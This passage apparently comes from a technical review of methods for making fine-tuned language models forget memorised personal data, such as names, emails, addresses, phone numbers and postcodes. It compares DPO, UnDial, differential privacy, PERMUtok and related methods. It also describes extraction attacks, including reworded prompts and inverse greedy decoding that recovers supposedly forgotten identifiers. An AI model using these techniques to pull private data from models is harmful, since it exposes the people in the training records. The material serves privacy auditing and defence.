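The DPO training was gentle by comparison. Its learning rate of 10⁻⁷ was 2,000 times lower than the one used for fine-tuning, and at a batch size of 32 the 5,636 pairs gave only about 176 steps. The plotted loss falls from 0.69 to roughly 0.6, which corresponds to a margin of about 20 nats per pair at the β of 0.01 used. That is still a substantial change, because each preferred and rejected answer was only 20 tokens long.

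A difference in design makes DPO and UnDial hard to compare. UnDial was trained on 6,000 names that did not overlap with the names used in the extraction tests, so its results measure whether unlearning some names makes the model less likely to produce others, not how well UnDial suppresses the names it was given. Szep and colleagues describe no such separation for the DPO pairs, so DPO may have had the easier test.

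### Financial texts and pathology reports

On the financial texts, the researchers ran the true-prefix test with greedy decoding and counted exact matches.

| Method | Accuracy | Names completed | Distinct names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 12.1% | 3,402 | 1,758 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 87.2% | 3,601 | 1,720 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 6 | 74.8% | 3,563 | 1,767 |
| Regularised variant | 81.1% | 3,297 | 1,534 |
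| UnDial | 76.2% | 2,717 | 1,323 |
| DPO | 79.2% | 2,616 | 1,167 |

The base model completed almost as many names as the fine-tuned one, and slightly more distinct names. Fine-tuning can therefore account for only a small part of the total. The synthetic texts repeat stock names such as "John Doe", which any language model can guess. DPO brought the count 23% below the base model's, so it must have suppressed many names that the model was guessing. It also lowered accuracy by eight points.

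The figure for UnDial is doubtful. In a separate breakdown by type of identifier, Szep and colleagues list 4,031 completed names for UnDial at nearly the same accuracy (76.5%), which would be more than after plain fine-tuning. They do not explain the difference.

On the pathology reports, no model completed a single name under greedy decoding. With 32 random samples per prefix, the base model produced 56 distinct names correctly and the fine-tuned model 51, so there was no sign of memorisation to remove. UnDial reduced the number only from 51 to 50 and lowered the F1 score from 0.86 to 0.72. A baseline audit would have shown the hospital that unlearning was unnecessary. The team did not try DPO on this dataset.

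### Discharge letters in the 1B model

The ordinary true-prefix test also found almost nothing on the discharge letters, with the base model and the fine-tuned model each completing one name. The comparison therefore depends on the harder version of that test, which adds the name's first letter, and on cross-memorisation, which counts any name from the records. For hospital names, a 90% match in spelling counted. The table gives averages and standard deviations over five training runs with different random seeds, except for differential privacy (three runs) and the base model (a single measurement).

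| Method | Task score | Correct names, first letter given | Distinct correct names | Any name, ordinary prefix | Any name, first letter given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.523 | 25 | 15 | 1,940 | 9,638 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.719 ± 0.004 | 45.6 ± 25.6 | 14.0 ± 1.4 | 1,562 ± 1,073 | 9,835 ± 2,813 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 6 | 0.701 ± 0.002 | 27.3 ± 5.5 | 13.0 ± 1.7 | 327 ± 149 | 7,013 ± 2,670 |
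| UnDial | 0.700 ± 0.016 | 29.0 ± 4.4 | 13.8 ± 2.9 | 1,631 ± 656 | 10,066 ± 2,248 |
| DPO | 0.721 ± 0.008 | 31.0 ± 5.9 | 13.0 ± 2.0 | 1,343 ± 1,118 | 6,930 ± 2,673 |

After DPO, the average number of correct names fell by about a third, from 45.6 to 31.0, with no apparent harm to the task, but most of the drop comes from one fine-tuning run. Plain fine-tuning gave 91 correct names with one seed and between 29 and 36 with the other four. Without the run that gave 91, the averages are 34.3 before DPO and 31.0 after it. With one seed, DPO raised the count from 36 to 38.

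The number of distinct names hardly changed under any treatment. Even the run with 91 correct completions contained only 15 different names, the same number as the base model produced. In a hospital's letters, a senior doctor's name may occur hundreds of times, so a model that keeps producing that name will often be right without revealing anyone else's. The totals are also small, since 91 correct names is about one for every thousand in the letters. Fine-tuning had so little effect on this test that the study had little chance of showing which treatment best reverses it.

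DPO had a more consistent effect on the number of names of any kind that the model wrote. When the first letter was given, that number fell in all five runs, by 13% to 46%, and the average ended well below the base model's. Together with the financial results, this suggests that DPO taught the model to write fewer names in general, as expected from its masked training pairs.

Differential privacy did best in the small model by the researchers' own reading. With ordinary prefixes, it reduced the average count of any name by 79%, and it had the lowest average for correct names. It also needs no list of names to forget. Three other results make its advantage less convincing:

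- In a single run with the stricter ε of 2, the model produced 17,405 names from the records when given the first letter, against 5,624 with ε at 6 and the same seed's 11,754 after plain fine-tuning. A stronger limit on what the model can learn from each letter shouldn't triple real memorisation, so the count must be picking up something else.
- The models trained this way sometimes repeated themselves in the extraction tests. Repetitive text contains fewer names, whatever the model has memorised.
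- When the team drew 32 samples per prefix from one model of each kind, differential privacy gave 91 correct names, plain fine-tuning 71, UnDial 43 and DPO 42. The base model gave 82.

The guarantee also covers one letter at a time, so it offers much less protection to a person whose name occurs in many letters.

Differential privacy removes some of the improvement from fine-tuning, and how much depends heavily on the dataset. With ε at 6, it removed about 9% of the improvement on the discharge letters, 16% on the financial texts and 54% on the pathology reports, the smallest dataset. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found a larger loss on student essays and medical cases, where differential privacy reduced memorisation to the level of an untrained model only by removing most of the improvement.

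The regularised variant failed badly on the discharge letters. Even with ordinary prefixes, its 2,006 correct name completions included only 17 distinct names, so it had apparently fallen back on a few common ones. The researchers attribute this to a conflict between its two training objectives, since one fits the records while the other lowers the probability of the names in them.

### Differential privacy followed by DPO

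Since differential privacy seemed strongest on cross-memorisation and DPO on repeated sampling, the team tried training with differential privacy and then applying DPO. These are single runs on the discharge letters:

| Measure | Differential privacy | DPO | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task score | 0.699 | 0.708 | 0.682 |
| Any name, ordinary prefix | 161 | 1,163 | 155 |
| Correct names in 32 samples, ordinary prefix | 91 | 42 | 107 |
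| Correct names, first letter given | 30 | 31 | 34 |

The combined model still produced few names of any kind, but it gained none of DPO's advantage under sampling and had the lowest task score of the three. Its DPO loss also settled slightly higher. Szep and colleagues suggest that the earlier training limits what DPO can change. They tried only one seed, and different settings for the second stage might work better.

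### Larger models

The team repeated the comparison on the discharge letters with models of 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. Each cell shows the number of correct names when the first letter was given, the number of distinct names in brackets, and the task score. Every figure is from a single run, and the 1B column uses the seed with the unusually high count.

| Method | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
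| Base model | 25 (15), 0.523 | 40 (22), 0.548 | 83 (41), 0.399 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 91 (15), 0.715 | 57 (25), 0.730 | 48 (29), 0.739 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 6 | 30 (11), 0.699 | 23 (13), 0.700 | 50 (29), 0.715 |
| UnDial | 31 (13), 0.673 | 37 (20), 0.715 | 51 (22), 0.635 |
| DPO | 31 (13), 0.708 | 26 (13), 0.730 | 3 (3), 0.701 |

In the 8B model, DPO cut the number of correct names from 48 to 3, by far the largest effect in the study. Szep and colleagues suggest that a larger model makes better use of the preference pairs. UnDial raised the number of correct names to 51 and lowered the task score by a tenth of a point, although the number of distinct names fell from 29 to 22. Differential privacy no longer helped on this test.

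The 8B base model had never seen the letters, yet it completed 83 names, more than after fine-tuning. Gemma 3 12B, the largest base model tested, completed 51 names even without being given the first letter of each name. The letters are private, so these models were almost certainly guessing common names or copying names from earlier in the prefix, and larger models are better at both. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues prevent copying by starting each prompt after the last earlier occurrence of the same name. Szep and colleagues don't mention doing this or anything similar.

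The DPO model produced three correct names, compared with the base model's 83. That is far fewer than a retrained model would be expected to guess correctly by chance, so DPO strongly suppressed the names but did not remove them. The model had nearly stopped writing names at all. When the first letter was given, the number of times it wrote any name from the records fell from 7,564 to 43.

That may be what a hospital wants in a follow-up plan, but it could also be a sign of excessive masking. The task score is poorly suited to detecting excessive masking because the reference plans also have masked identifiers. A model that replaces every person's name with a placeholder loses no points, although one that also masks drug names should score lower. The score did fall, from 0.739 to 0.701, so a developer who gets a result like this should also count the placeholders.

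The trend across sizes is also uncertain because it rests on one run for each size. In the 1B model, changing only the seed moved the count of names with ordinary prefixes from 376 to 2,925. The learning rate can also change the trend. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that the largest model in their essay experiments memorised the most when every size used the same learning rate, and the least once they lowered its rate. Szep and colleagues list a learning rate for each method and dataset, but not for each size.

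### The test with reworded prompts

The researchers then put an instruction around the same prefixes in three different ways, to test whether the 1B models had memorised more names than the plain prefixes had revealed. The table shows how many distinct names from the records each model produced without being given the first letter, whether or not the name was correct for the prefix.

| Prompt | Base model | Plain fine-tuning | DPO |
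|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix alone | 719 | 1,334 | 1,009 |
| Request to continue a training document exactly | 16,923 | 16,843 | 16,735 |
| Request to recover text seen in training | 17,282 | 17,725 | 17,132 |
| Prefix presented as a confidential document | 2,719 | 3,220 | 3,339 |

After DPO, the model produced about 17,000 distinct names when asked to recover text, only 3% fewer than before. If the plain prefix gives only a lower bound on memorisation, as Szep and colleagues argue, DPO left nearly all the memorised names easy to extract.

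The base model, though, produced 17,282 distinct names without having been trained on the letters, slightly more than the DPO model. Some will be common German names that match a record by chance, but 17,282 is about two different names for every three letters in the collection, which seems too many for chance alone. A likelier explanation is that a model told to reproduce a text exactly first repeats the passage in its prompt, including the names. The researchers don't say whether they excluded names that were already in the prompt.

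The counts of correct names don't support hidden memorisation either. With ordinary prefixes, no reworded prompt produced more than two correct names from any model. With the first letter given, rewording the prompts lowered the DPO model's count from 31 to between 8 and 23, and the fine-tuned model's from 91 to between 20 and 29.

The results are slightly less clear for the prompt that presents the prefix as a confidential document. With this prompt, the DPO model produced 23% more distinct names than the base model, and no fewer than the plain fine-tuned model. The extra names could be memorised, or the two fine-tuned models may use more German surnames because their text more closely resembles German hospital records.

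The comparison has to be made name by name rather than by totals, because the models may have produced different names. Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Prune the Leaky Neurons*, count a name as extracted only if the base model does not produce it too. Even under that rule, they extracted 474 names from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model fine-tuned on 5,000 synthetic texts, and 126 from one fine-tuned on court cases. A higher count than in Munich is to be expected, because their models had trained on the names directly, but the result shows that memorisation can still be detected with this control. For the discharge letters, an auditor should also exclude names that are in the prompt and run the same test on names from letters the model has never seen.

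### Using the results in practice

A developer with an 8B model and a large collection of similar letters has good reason to try DPO first. The study's settings, with β at 0.01 and a very low learning rate, are a sensible starting point. The computing requirements are modest, since each fine-tuning run took at most 24 hours on a single processor and each set of extraction tests took at most 12. For a model of about a billion parameters, the results don't justify choosing one treatment over another on privacy grounds. Differential privacy is an option only if the developer is willing to retrain from the base model, and 2,000 reports are probably too few for it.

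The drop from 45.6 to 31.0 is not a reliable estimate of how much protection DPO provides. A reliable estimate requires several seeds, along with the distinct counts, controls and untreated names that belong in any baseline audit.

Singling out frequent names for treatment may not help much. In the 1B model, a name's frequency in the letters explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the model produced it. That figure covers only names the model produced at least once, so it is little help in predicting which names the model never produces.

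The results also come only from models trained with adapters. *Evaluating Memorization in Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, a workshop study of three language models, found that such methods carry a lower privacy risk than standard fine-tuning. A hospital that trained all of a model's weights on its letters may therefore start with much more memorised data than the Munich models held, and can't assume the same defence would be enough.

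## How the effect differs between names, addresses, emails and numbers

A treatment can suppress most of one type of identifier and leave another almost unchanged. In the Munich study, disclosure of street addresses fell the most. In other experiments, phone numbers stopped appearing in the output entirely, while job titles and diseases still appeared. Much of the variation reflects how often a model that never saw the data would guess correctly, so each type needs its own baseline.

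### Financial texts and hospital letters by type

The Munich study, *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, breaks down some results for its 1-billion-parameter Llama model by type of identifier. These results cover identifiers that the model completed exactly on the synthetic financial texts, in the true-prefix test with greedy decoding. Percentages show the change from plain fine-tuning.

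| Identifier | Base model | Plain fine-tuning | DPO | UnDial | Differential privacy, ε = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 3,402 | 3,601 | 2,616 (−27%) | 4,031 (+12%) | 3,563 (−1%) |
| Companies | 3,092 | 2,892 | 2,024 (−30%) | 3,007 (+4%) | 3,030 (+5%) |
| Emails | 2,176 | 2,695 | 2,586 (−4%) | 2,088 (−23%) | 2,332 (−13%) |
| Addresses | 577 | 990 | 295 (−70%) | 457 (−54%) | 739 (−25%) |
| All others, including phone and account numbers | 342 | 295 | 145 (−51%) | 306 (+4%) | 337 (+14%) |

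The base model's counts show roughly how many identifiers a model can guess or copy from the prompt. Fine-tuning added 519 emails, 413 addresses and 199 names, and these increases are the clearest sign of memorisation. Szep and colleagues write that fine-tuning made leakage worse for every type in this dataset, but their counts for companies and the remaining types fell.

After DPO, the count of addresses was 49% below the base model's, and the count of names was also well below it, so DPO suppressed many guesses of both types. Emails stayed 19% above the base model's count, which a developer who checked only names would have missed. DPO had removed only 109 of the 519 emails that fine-tuning added.

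UnDial reduced emails by 4% and addresses by 21% relative to the base model. Its result for names is uncertain because the paper gives conflicting counts. Names fell by 25% if the main comparison's count of 2,717 is correct, but rose by 12% otherwise.

The training data also differed. Szep and colleagues trained UnDial on 17,692 names and no other identifiers, while the DPO pairs masked every identifier in each 20-token passage. The falls in emails and addresses after UnDial were therefore side effects of training on names. The researchers say UnDial is particularly strong on structured identifiers such as emails, but their experiment didn't measure how well it works on emails when trained on them.

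For the discharge letters, they published counts by type for DPO but not for UnDial:

| Identifier | Base model | Plain fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 1,339 | 1,342 | 1,218 |
| Dates, first character given | 1,460 | 1,606 | 1,384 |
| Postcodes | 775 | 30 | 12 |
| Postcodes, first character given | 591 | 0 | 0 |
| Addresses | 33 | 2 | 0 |
| Addresses, first character given | 37 | 12 | 12 |

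DPO reduced the number of dates the model completed by 9% with the ordinary prefix and by 14% with the first character given. Most of the remaining dates are probably not memorised, since the base model completed nearly as many. Discharge letters often repeat a date, such as the day the patient went home, so the model can copy it from earlier in the prefix.

The base model's 775 correct postcodes included only 19 distinct codes, so it was probably repeating a few common local ones. Fine-tuning on the letters cut the number of correct postcodes from 775 to 30 before any privacy treatment. The DPO model produced 98% fewer correct postcodes than the base model, but nearly all of that fall happened during fine-tuning.

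### Jobs, diseases and insurance numbers

Parii, van Osch and Sun (2025), in *Machine Unlearning of Personally Identifiable Information in Large Language Models*, built a benchmark called UnlearnPII to compare 16 categories of personal data. It has 225 invented people with ten questions and answers each, covering general, banking and medical details. The team fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B until the models had memorised the answers, then tried to make them forget 200. They tested the result with four kinds of question:

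- Direct questions use the wording from training.
- Paraphrased questions ask for the same answer in five new wordings.
- One-hop questions supply one of a person's identifiers and ask for another.
- Inverted questions reverse the original one, for instance by giving a phone number and asking whose it is.

Their own method, PERMUtok, makes the model treat a known person as a stranger. The developer takes a question about Marta Ilves and replaces the tokens of her name with similar ones, so that it might ask about "Marva Ilvas". The model's predictions for this altered question $\tilde{x}$ contain little that is specific to Marta. The method then subtracts a multiple of the predictions for the real question $x$, which lowers the memorised answer further. In terms of logits, the training target is

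$$z_{\text{target}} = z(\tilde{x}) - C\,z(x)$$

where $C$ is a constant that the developer chooses. The model trains towards this target on the real question, and trains in the ordinary way on a retain set. If $C$ were zero, the target would be close to what a retrained model might predict. The subtraction makes forgetting stronger but can push the true answer below that level. PERMUtok adapts an earlier method, PERMU, which adds noise to the model's internal representation of the name instead of changing the text.

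The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B gave the identifier it was supposed to forget. Utility is a score from 0 to 1 for knowledge the model was supposed to keep.

| Method | Direct | Paraphrased | One-hop | Inverted | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained without the forget set | 0.5% | 0.3% | 1.9% | 1.5% | 0.69 |
| PERMUtok | 0.5% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 4.5% | 0.55 |
| PERMU | 0.2% | 0.6% | 3.6% | 12.3% | 0.55 |
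| Gradient difference | 13.7% | 18.9% | 7.6% | 10.5% | 0.45 |
| NPO | 28.8% | 36.3% | 9.4% | 14.5% | 0.08 |
| NPO with KL term | 76.9% | 78.8% | 50.9% | 31.5% | 0.57 |
| DPO with KL term | 25.0% | 75.5% | 60.4% | 27.5% | 0.60 |

The model trained without the forget set still gave a few correct answers, which Parii and colleagues attribute to usernames that can be guessed from a person's name. PERMUtok matched that model on direct questions but gave three times as many correct answers to inverted ones, so some of the link from identifier to person had survived.

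DPO with a KL term leaked three times as often on paraphrased questions as on direct ones, so the training had mostly suppressed answers to one wording. Llama 2 showed no such gap, with both rates at 61%. Parii and colleagues ran the rival methods with default settings, and the SemEval competition showed how much tuning can change a method's results. The table omits DPO and NPO with ordinary training on the retain set because the paper gives identical leakage figures for the two, probably through a copying error.

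After PERMUtok, most categories had no leakage on direct or paraphrased questions. Leakage was highest for occupations (9%), diseases (6.7%), treatments (6.2%) and health insurance numbers (5.3%), while email addresses and Twitter usernames leaked less often. Parii and colleagues suggest that occupations and medical terms are harder to forget because the model connects them with many other facts. The occupation "software engineer", for example, implies a certain education and set of skills.

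The ranking is based on few identifiers. The 1,200 direct and paraphrased questions average 75 per category, with six questions for each identifier. If the model retained a single job title and revealed it in response to all six wordings, the rate for occupations would be about 8%. The health insurance numbers also fit the explanation poorly. They are arbitrary strings of letters and digits, unrelated to anything else and too long to guess, so the model must have leaked them from memory.

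PERMUtok needed very large adapters. With adapters of rank 32, the model still answered 35% of the direct questions, and leakage fell to the level of full fine-tuning only at rank 512. Parii and colleagues suspect that their heavy fine-tuning on personal data had spread it over many weights, so a smaller rank might be enough for data that the model memorised less thoroughly.

### Phone numbers and street addresses

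Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Privacy Amnesia for Large Language Models*, change as little of each identifier as possible. Their method finds the one token that the rest of the identifier depends on, unlearns it, and then trains the model on a false value.

To find the token, the developer measures the loss $H_k$ at each token $k$ of the identifier and computes

$$D_k = \frac{H_k - H_{k+1}}{H_k}$$

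This quantity, which Kuo and colleagues call the memorisation factor, is largest where the model is unsure of a token but confident about the next one. Suppose Marta Ilves's number splits into five tokens with these losses:

| Token | 020 | 794 | 6 | 0 | 318 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Memorisation factor | −5.0 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.50 | – |

The model is uncertain at 794, but given that token it can produce the rest, so 794 is the key token. The developer applies gradient ascent to that token alone, then trains the model in the ordinary way on Marta's name followed by an invented phone number. This last step, which the paper calls memory implanting, mainly repairs the damage from gradient ascent. Without it, phone numbers were equally well protected, but average perplexity rose from 16 to 298.

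Kuo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on Enron emails and, separately, on fraud emails. They then asked the models for 468 people's phone numbers and 790 people's addresses in the Enron data, and for 50 of each in the fraud data. The risk score is a sum over people, each of whom contributes at most about one point for correct or partly correct answers, averaged over the prompts.

| Identifier and data | Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After treatment |
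|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone numbers, Enron | Llama 2 7B | 0.4 | 69.8 | 0 |
| Phone numbers, Enron | Llama 3 8B | 0 | 41.8 | 0 |
| Phone numbers, fraud emails | Llama 2 7B | 0 | 13.7 | 0.3 |
| Addresses, Enron | Llama 2 7B | 16.0 | 60.8 | 7.3 |
| Addresses, Enron | Llama 3 8B | 16.2 | 48.9 | 14.9 |
| Addresses, fraud emails | Llama 2 7B | 2.8 | 11.7 | 3.0 |

(The 41.8 is the average of the three attacks on that model. The average printed in the paper repeats the figure for addresses.)

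According to the paper's abstract, the method eliminated phone number exposure and cut address exposure by 9.8% to 87.6%. The address range compares the method with rival defences on Llama 2, not with the untreated model. The method's address score of 7.3 is 9.8% below that of DEPN, which switches off neurons linked to private data, and 87.6% below that of training on an empty response. Compared with the fine-tuned model, address scores fell by 88%, 70% and 74% in the three experiments. The method eliminated phone number exposure on the Enron data and almost eliminated it on the fraud emails.

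The treatment worked almost equally well on addresses and phone numbers, measured by how much of the increase from fine-tuning it reversed. In the fraud emails, it reversed 98% of the increase for both types. In both Enron experiments, it reversed the whole increase for addresses. Addresses look harder to suppress in the figures above because even models that had never been fine-tuned on the emails scored well above zero on them.

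Llama 2 rarely gave a complete address at any stage. It gave an average of 2.3 of the 790 exactly before fine-tuning, 1.6 after fine-tuning and 1.0 after treatment. Nearly all of the address score came from partial answers, such as the right state or city. The fine-tuned model's phone numbers were usually either exactly right or wrong, and it gave an average of 66.7 of the 468 in full.

Email addresses were not resistant in this study either. In a smaller test with 281 Enron addresses, the treated model produced none of them, but Kuo and colleagues report no figure for the untreated model. Many Enron addresses can be guessed from the owner's name, so a model retrained without this data would probably produce some of them.

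The treated Llama 2 still had some phone numbers memorised. When the prompt supplied each number up to and including its key token, the model completed 9.8 of the 468 on average. In the paper's example, that leaves six digits to complete, far too many to guess. Suppressing the key token left some of the later digits memorised, a weakness to be expected when training concentrates on a single token.

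Kuo and colleagues also tried a false value that differs from the real number only in the key token. It scored better on writing quality and just as well on privacy, but it is a poor choice because it trains the model on nearly all of the real digits.

### Pushing harder on riskier identifiers

None of these methods distinguishes identifiers by how much harm their leak would do. *UnPII* (Jeon, Kwon and Koo, 2026) adds that distinction to gradient ascent, NPO or DPO by multiplying the loss on each record by $1 + R$, where $R$ is a risk index between 0 and 1.

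The index starts from seven scores for each type of identifier: how well it identifies a person, how sensitive it is, how useful it is to an attacker, how easily someone can link it to other data, how hard it is to change, how widely people expose it in normal use, and how serious the legal consequences of a leak are. The printed formula first multiplies together the weighted scores of identifier $i$ on all $k$ factors:

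$$P_i = (w_{i1}a_{i1}) \times (w_{i2}a_{i2}) \times \dots \times (w_{ik}a_{ik})$$

Here $a_{i1}$ is the identifier's score on the first factor, and $w_{i1}$ is the weight that an organisation gives to that factor. For a record with $l$ identifiers, the index is then

$$R = \tanh(r), \qquad r = P_1 + \dots + P_l + 0.025\,kl$$

The hyperbolic tangent keeps the result below 1.

For a single identifier, the last term of $r$ is 0.175. Gender, the lowest-risk type in the paper's list, scores 0.3, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 on the factors. With every weight set to 1, the product is 0.0004, so $r$ is 0.1754 and $R$ is 0.174. A social security number scores 1 on every factor except exposure, where it scores 0.8. The product is 0.8, so $r$ is 0.975 and $R$ is 0.751.

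The text describes a different calculation, an inner product of weights and scores, in which the weighted scores are added instead of multiplied and the weights must add up to 1. With seven equal weights, the sum is 0.343 for gender and 0.971 for a social security number.

| Calculation | Gender | Social security number |
|---|---|---|
| Product as printed, all weights 1 | 0.174 | 0.751 |
| Inner product, equal weights | 0.476 | 0.817 |
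| Index published in the paper | 0.173 | 0.513 |

The published values fit neither calculation. They would fit a product if the seven weights multiplied to about 0.49, but weights that add up to 1 have a product of at most about one in 820,000, which would give every single identifier an index of 0.173. Anyone using the index would need to choose one formula and recalculate the values.

With the published index, the loss weights are 1.173 for gender and 1.513 for a social security number, so the riskier identifier is weighted only 29% more heavily. Jeon and colleagues report that the weighting improved their combined score by up to 5% on a Llama 2 model trained on 1,700 invented records, but made unlearning take 27.5% longer on average. The weighting made results worse in at least one setting, gradient ascent on 5% of the records.

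One part of their combined score, which they call generalisability, is higher when the model also forgets training records outside the forget set. Most developers would want to avoid this, although it may suit a company that wants to suppress all personal data. For one person's erasure request, the score would count damage to other people's records as success.

The index measures the harm from leaking an identifier, not how hard the identifier is to suppress. An occupation, for example, may be less harmful to leak than a phone number but harder to suppress. Jeon and colleagues show progress by type only for the weighted versions, so their results can't show whether the weighting helped the riskiest types in particular. To account for both harm and difficulty, a developer could set a stricter limit on leakage for high-risk types and continue the treatment until each type meets its limit.

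### Testing the explanations

How easily a model can guess each type of data explains part of the pattern in the Munich study. On the financial texts, the base model completed 94% as many names as the fine-tuned model, 81% as many emails and 58% as many addresses. Removing only what fine-tuning had added would therefore cut names by about 6%, emails by 19% and addresses by 42%. UnDial's reductions were close to this for emails (23%) and addresses (54%). DPO's results do not fit this explanation, since it cut names by far more than 6% and emails by far less than 19%.

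Small changes in a prompt can also affect guesses. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* found that English prompts produced slightly more correct email addresses than prompts in the person's own language, mainly Gmail ones. Luo and colleagues suspect that the word "mail" in the prompt makes the model more likely to produce "gmail". This is another reason to use the same wording in both audits.

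Answers that many people share seem especially persistent. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested unlearning on models that take images as well as text, using 60 invented people. After unlearning, the models still gave the right gender in 100% of cases and the right medication in 98.7%, but the right ID number in only 30.7% and the right address in 32%. Sun and colleagues link this order to how often people share an answer. Guessing would get gender right about half the time, so it can't explain the whole effect. Training on retained people probably also reinforces any answer they share with a forgotten person, which would also fit the results for diseases and treatments in UnlearnPII.

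Kuo and colleagues suggest that addresses kept a higher score than phone numbers because they are longer and less structured. But structure is a poor general explanation, because dates and health insurance numbers both have fixed formats, yet dates barely changed in the hospital letters and health insurance numbers were among the hardest categories in UnlearnPII. Length might matter because a model has more chances to make a mistake when completing a long identifier. If a treatment gave each token a 10% chance of being wrong, a four-token identifier would be reproduced correctly 66% of the time and a ten-token one 35%. That could help explain the large fall in addresses on the financial texts, but emails are also fairly long and DPO hardly reduced them.

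How a model splits numbers into tokens made no visible difference in the phone number experiments. Llama 2 splits numbers into single digits and Llama 3 into groups of up to three, and the treatment reduced the Enron phone score to zero in both. The choice of which token to unlearn did matter. When Kuo and colleagues always unlearned the first token of a phone number in Llama 2, the score stayed at 26.7, compared with 2.3 for the second and 1.1 for the third. Many phone numbers share their opening characters, so suppressing those does little to separate one person's number from another's. For addresses, unlearning the third token protected better than unlearning the chosen key token (4.4 against 7.3) but damaged the model more.

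Exact matching can miss leaked data that has more than one valid spelling. It counts "12 High St" as wrong if the record has "12 High Street", so addresses and job titles can look better suppressed than they are. This can't explain why occupations had the highest leakage rate in UnlearnPII, which also used exact matching. Parii and colleagues tried approximate matching, but it either produced too many false positives or made little difference.

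UnDial might have reduced emails after training only on names because the two overlap. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) found that a model was more likely to start reproducing an email address if later training data shared character sequences with it. Training that makes names less likely could therefore make email addresses containing those names less likely too. Whether the Munich results support this depends on the disputed name count. A 25% fall in names would fit the explanation, since emails fell by about as much, but a 12% rise would not. Street addresses fell even more than emails, so the training must also have had some broader effect.

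Models may also memorise some types of personal data better than others to begin with, but the evidence on names is mixed. *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA* (2025) scores each token by how strongly it indicates that a text was in the training data. In a collection of news articles, people's names and the titles of works had the highest average scores. In a synthetic privacy dataset, tokens from personal data scored slightly lower than the rest.

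Scoring rules affect every comparison between types. In the Munich study, a hospital name or address counted if it was a 90% match, while a postcode counted only if every digit was right. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) recovered up to 97% of supposedly forgotten postcodes in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They use a different error measure for each type. For birth years, the error is the distance from the true year divided by 20, capped at 1. Their invented people were born between 1975 and 2005, so a model that always answered 1990 would have an average error of 0.39. For postcodes, the error is the share of the six characters that are wrong, and random guessing in the right format would give about 0.93. The same error for both types would therefore mean very different amounts of remaining information.

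### Patterns that recur across studies

More than one study supports each of three patterns. Phone and ID numbers usually become rare in a treated model's ordinary answers, as in the experiments by Kuo and colleagues, in UnlearnPII and in the image-and-text models. Details that a person has in common with others, or that someone could infer from a name, are more likely to remain. Street addresses also became much rarer in tests on the Munich financial texts and on the Enron and fraud emails, under three different methods.

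The finding that DPO hardly affects emails comes only from the Munich financial texts, where each method had a single run by type. Kuo and colleagues reduced emails to zero with another method, so emails do not resist every method. The ranking of occupations above diseases and treatments and the finding that health insurance numbers persist both come from UnlearnPII alone. The evidence on names is too inconsistent to say whether they are easier or harder to suppress than other types.

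A developer treating several types of personal data should include each type in the data used for preference optimisation or unlearning. For each type, the treated model should be right about as often as a model that never saw the personal data. That rate is close to zero for an arbitrary phone number but about half for gender, so a treated model that never gave the right gender would reveal it by elimination.

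## Checking the output probabilities for suppressed data

Most tests so far examine the text a treated model produces. Someone who has the weights can also read the probability the model gives to every possible answer, including answers it never produces. A treatment that has only suppressed an identifier may leave it far more or far less likely than other values of the same type. In August 2026, Hu and colleagues showed that a difference in either direction can be enough to recover the identifier.

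### Why a very low probability identifies the true value

Suppose Marta Ilves, the invented person from the earlier examples, has a Canadian postcode that begins with N5. An auditor asks the model for her postcode, supplies the start of the answer, up to the N, and compares the probabilities of the ten possible next digits. The figures in this table are invented, and each model's ten probabilities add up to one.

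| | Original model | After gradient ascent | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| True digit, 5 | 0.91 | 0.000001 | 0.10 |
| Each of the other nine digits | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.08 to 0.12 |
| Most likely digit | 5 | a wrong digit | any digit |
| Least likely digit | a wrong digit | 5 | any digit |

Gradient ascent keeps lowering the probability of the true digit, say 5, but its objective doesn't require lowering the other nine as far. The model will almost never write 5, so testing its answers won't reveal the digit. But an auditor who picks the least likely digit will get the right one. In the retrained model, the least likely digit would be the right one only about one time in ten.

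Hu and colleagues call the rule restricted inverse greedy decoding. At each position $t$, the software picks

$$v_t = \underset{v \in \mathcal{V}_t}{\arg\min}\; p(v \mid q, v_1, \dots, v_{t-1})$$

where $q$ is the question with the start of the answer, and $\mathcal{V}_t$ contains only the tokens that the format allows at that position. For a Canadian postcode, the allowed tokens alternate between letters and digits. Without this restriction, the rule would pick some irrelevant token, since a vocabulary has tens of thousands of them and many are even less likely than the true digit.

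The rule can recover a whole postcode because gradient ascent lowers the probability of each character given the true characters before it. If the auditor has chosen correctly so far, the next true character should also stand out for its low probability. Random guessing would get all six characters right about once in 17.6 million attempts.

Researchers working on image classifiers noticed a similar problem years ago and call it the Streisand effect, after the singer whose attempt to hide photographs of her house drew attention to them. *Breaking the Trilemma of Privacy, Utility, Efficiency via Controllable Machine Unlearning* (2023) describes it as unusual behaviour that reveals which samples a model has forgotten. In one experiment in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (2019), a retrained classifier got 29% of the forgotten images wrong, while a classifier made to hide the right answer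 got 100% wrong. *FaLW* (2026) bases a stopping rule on this idea, under which unlearning should end once a forgotten item's probability looks like that of items the model has never seen.

### Four hundred invented people

Hu and colleagues combined 20 first names with 20 surnames to invent 400 people, and gave each a birth year, a blood type, a postcode and a Canadian social insurance number. They worded each question in four ways, which produced 6,400 question-and-answer pairs. They then trained adapters for DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B on these pairs until the models had memorised the answers.

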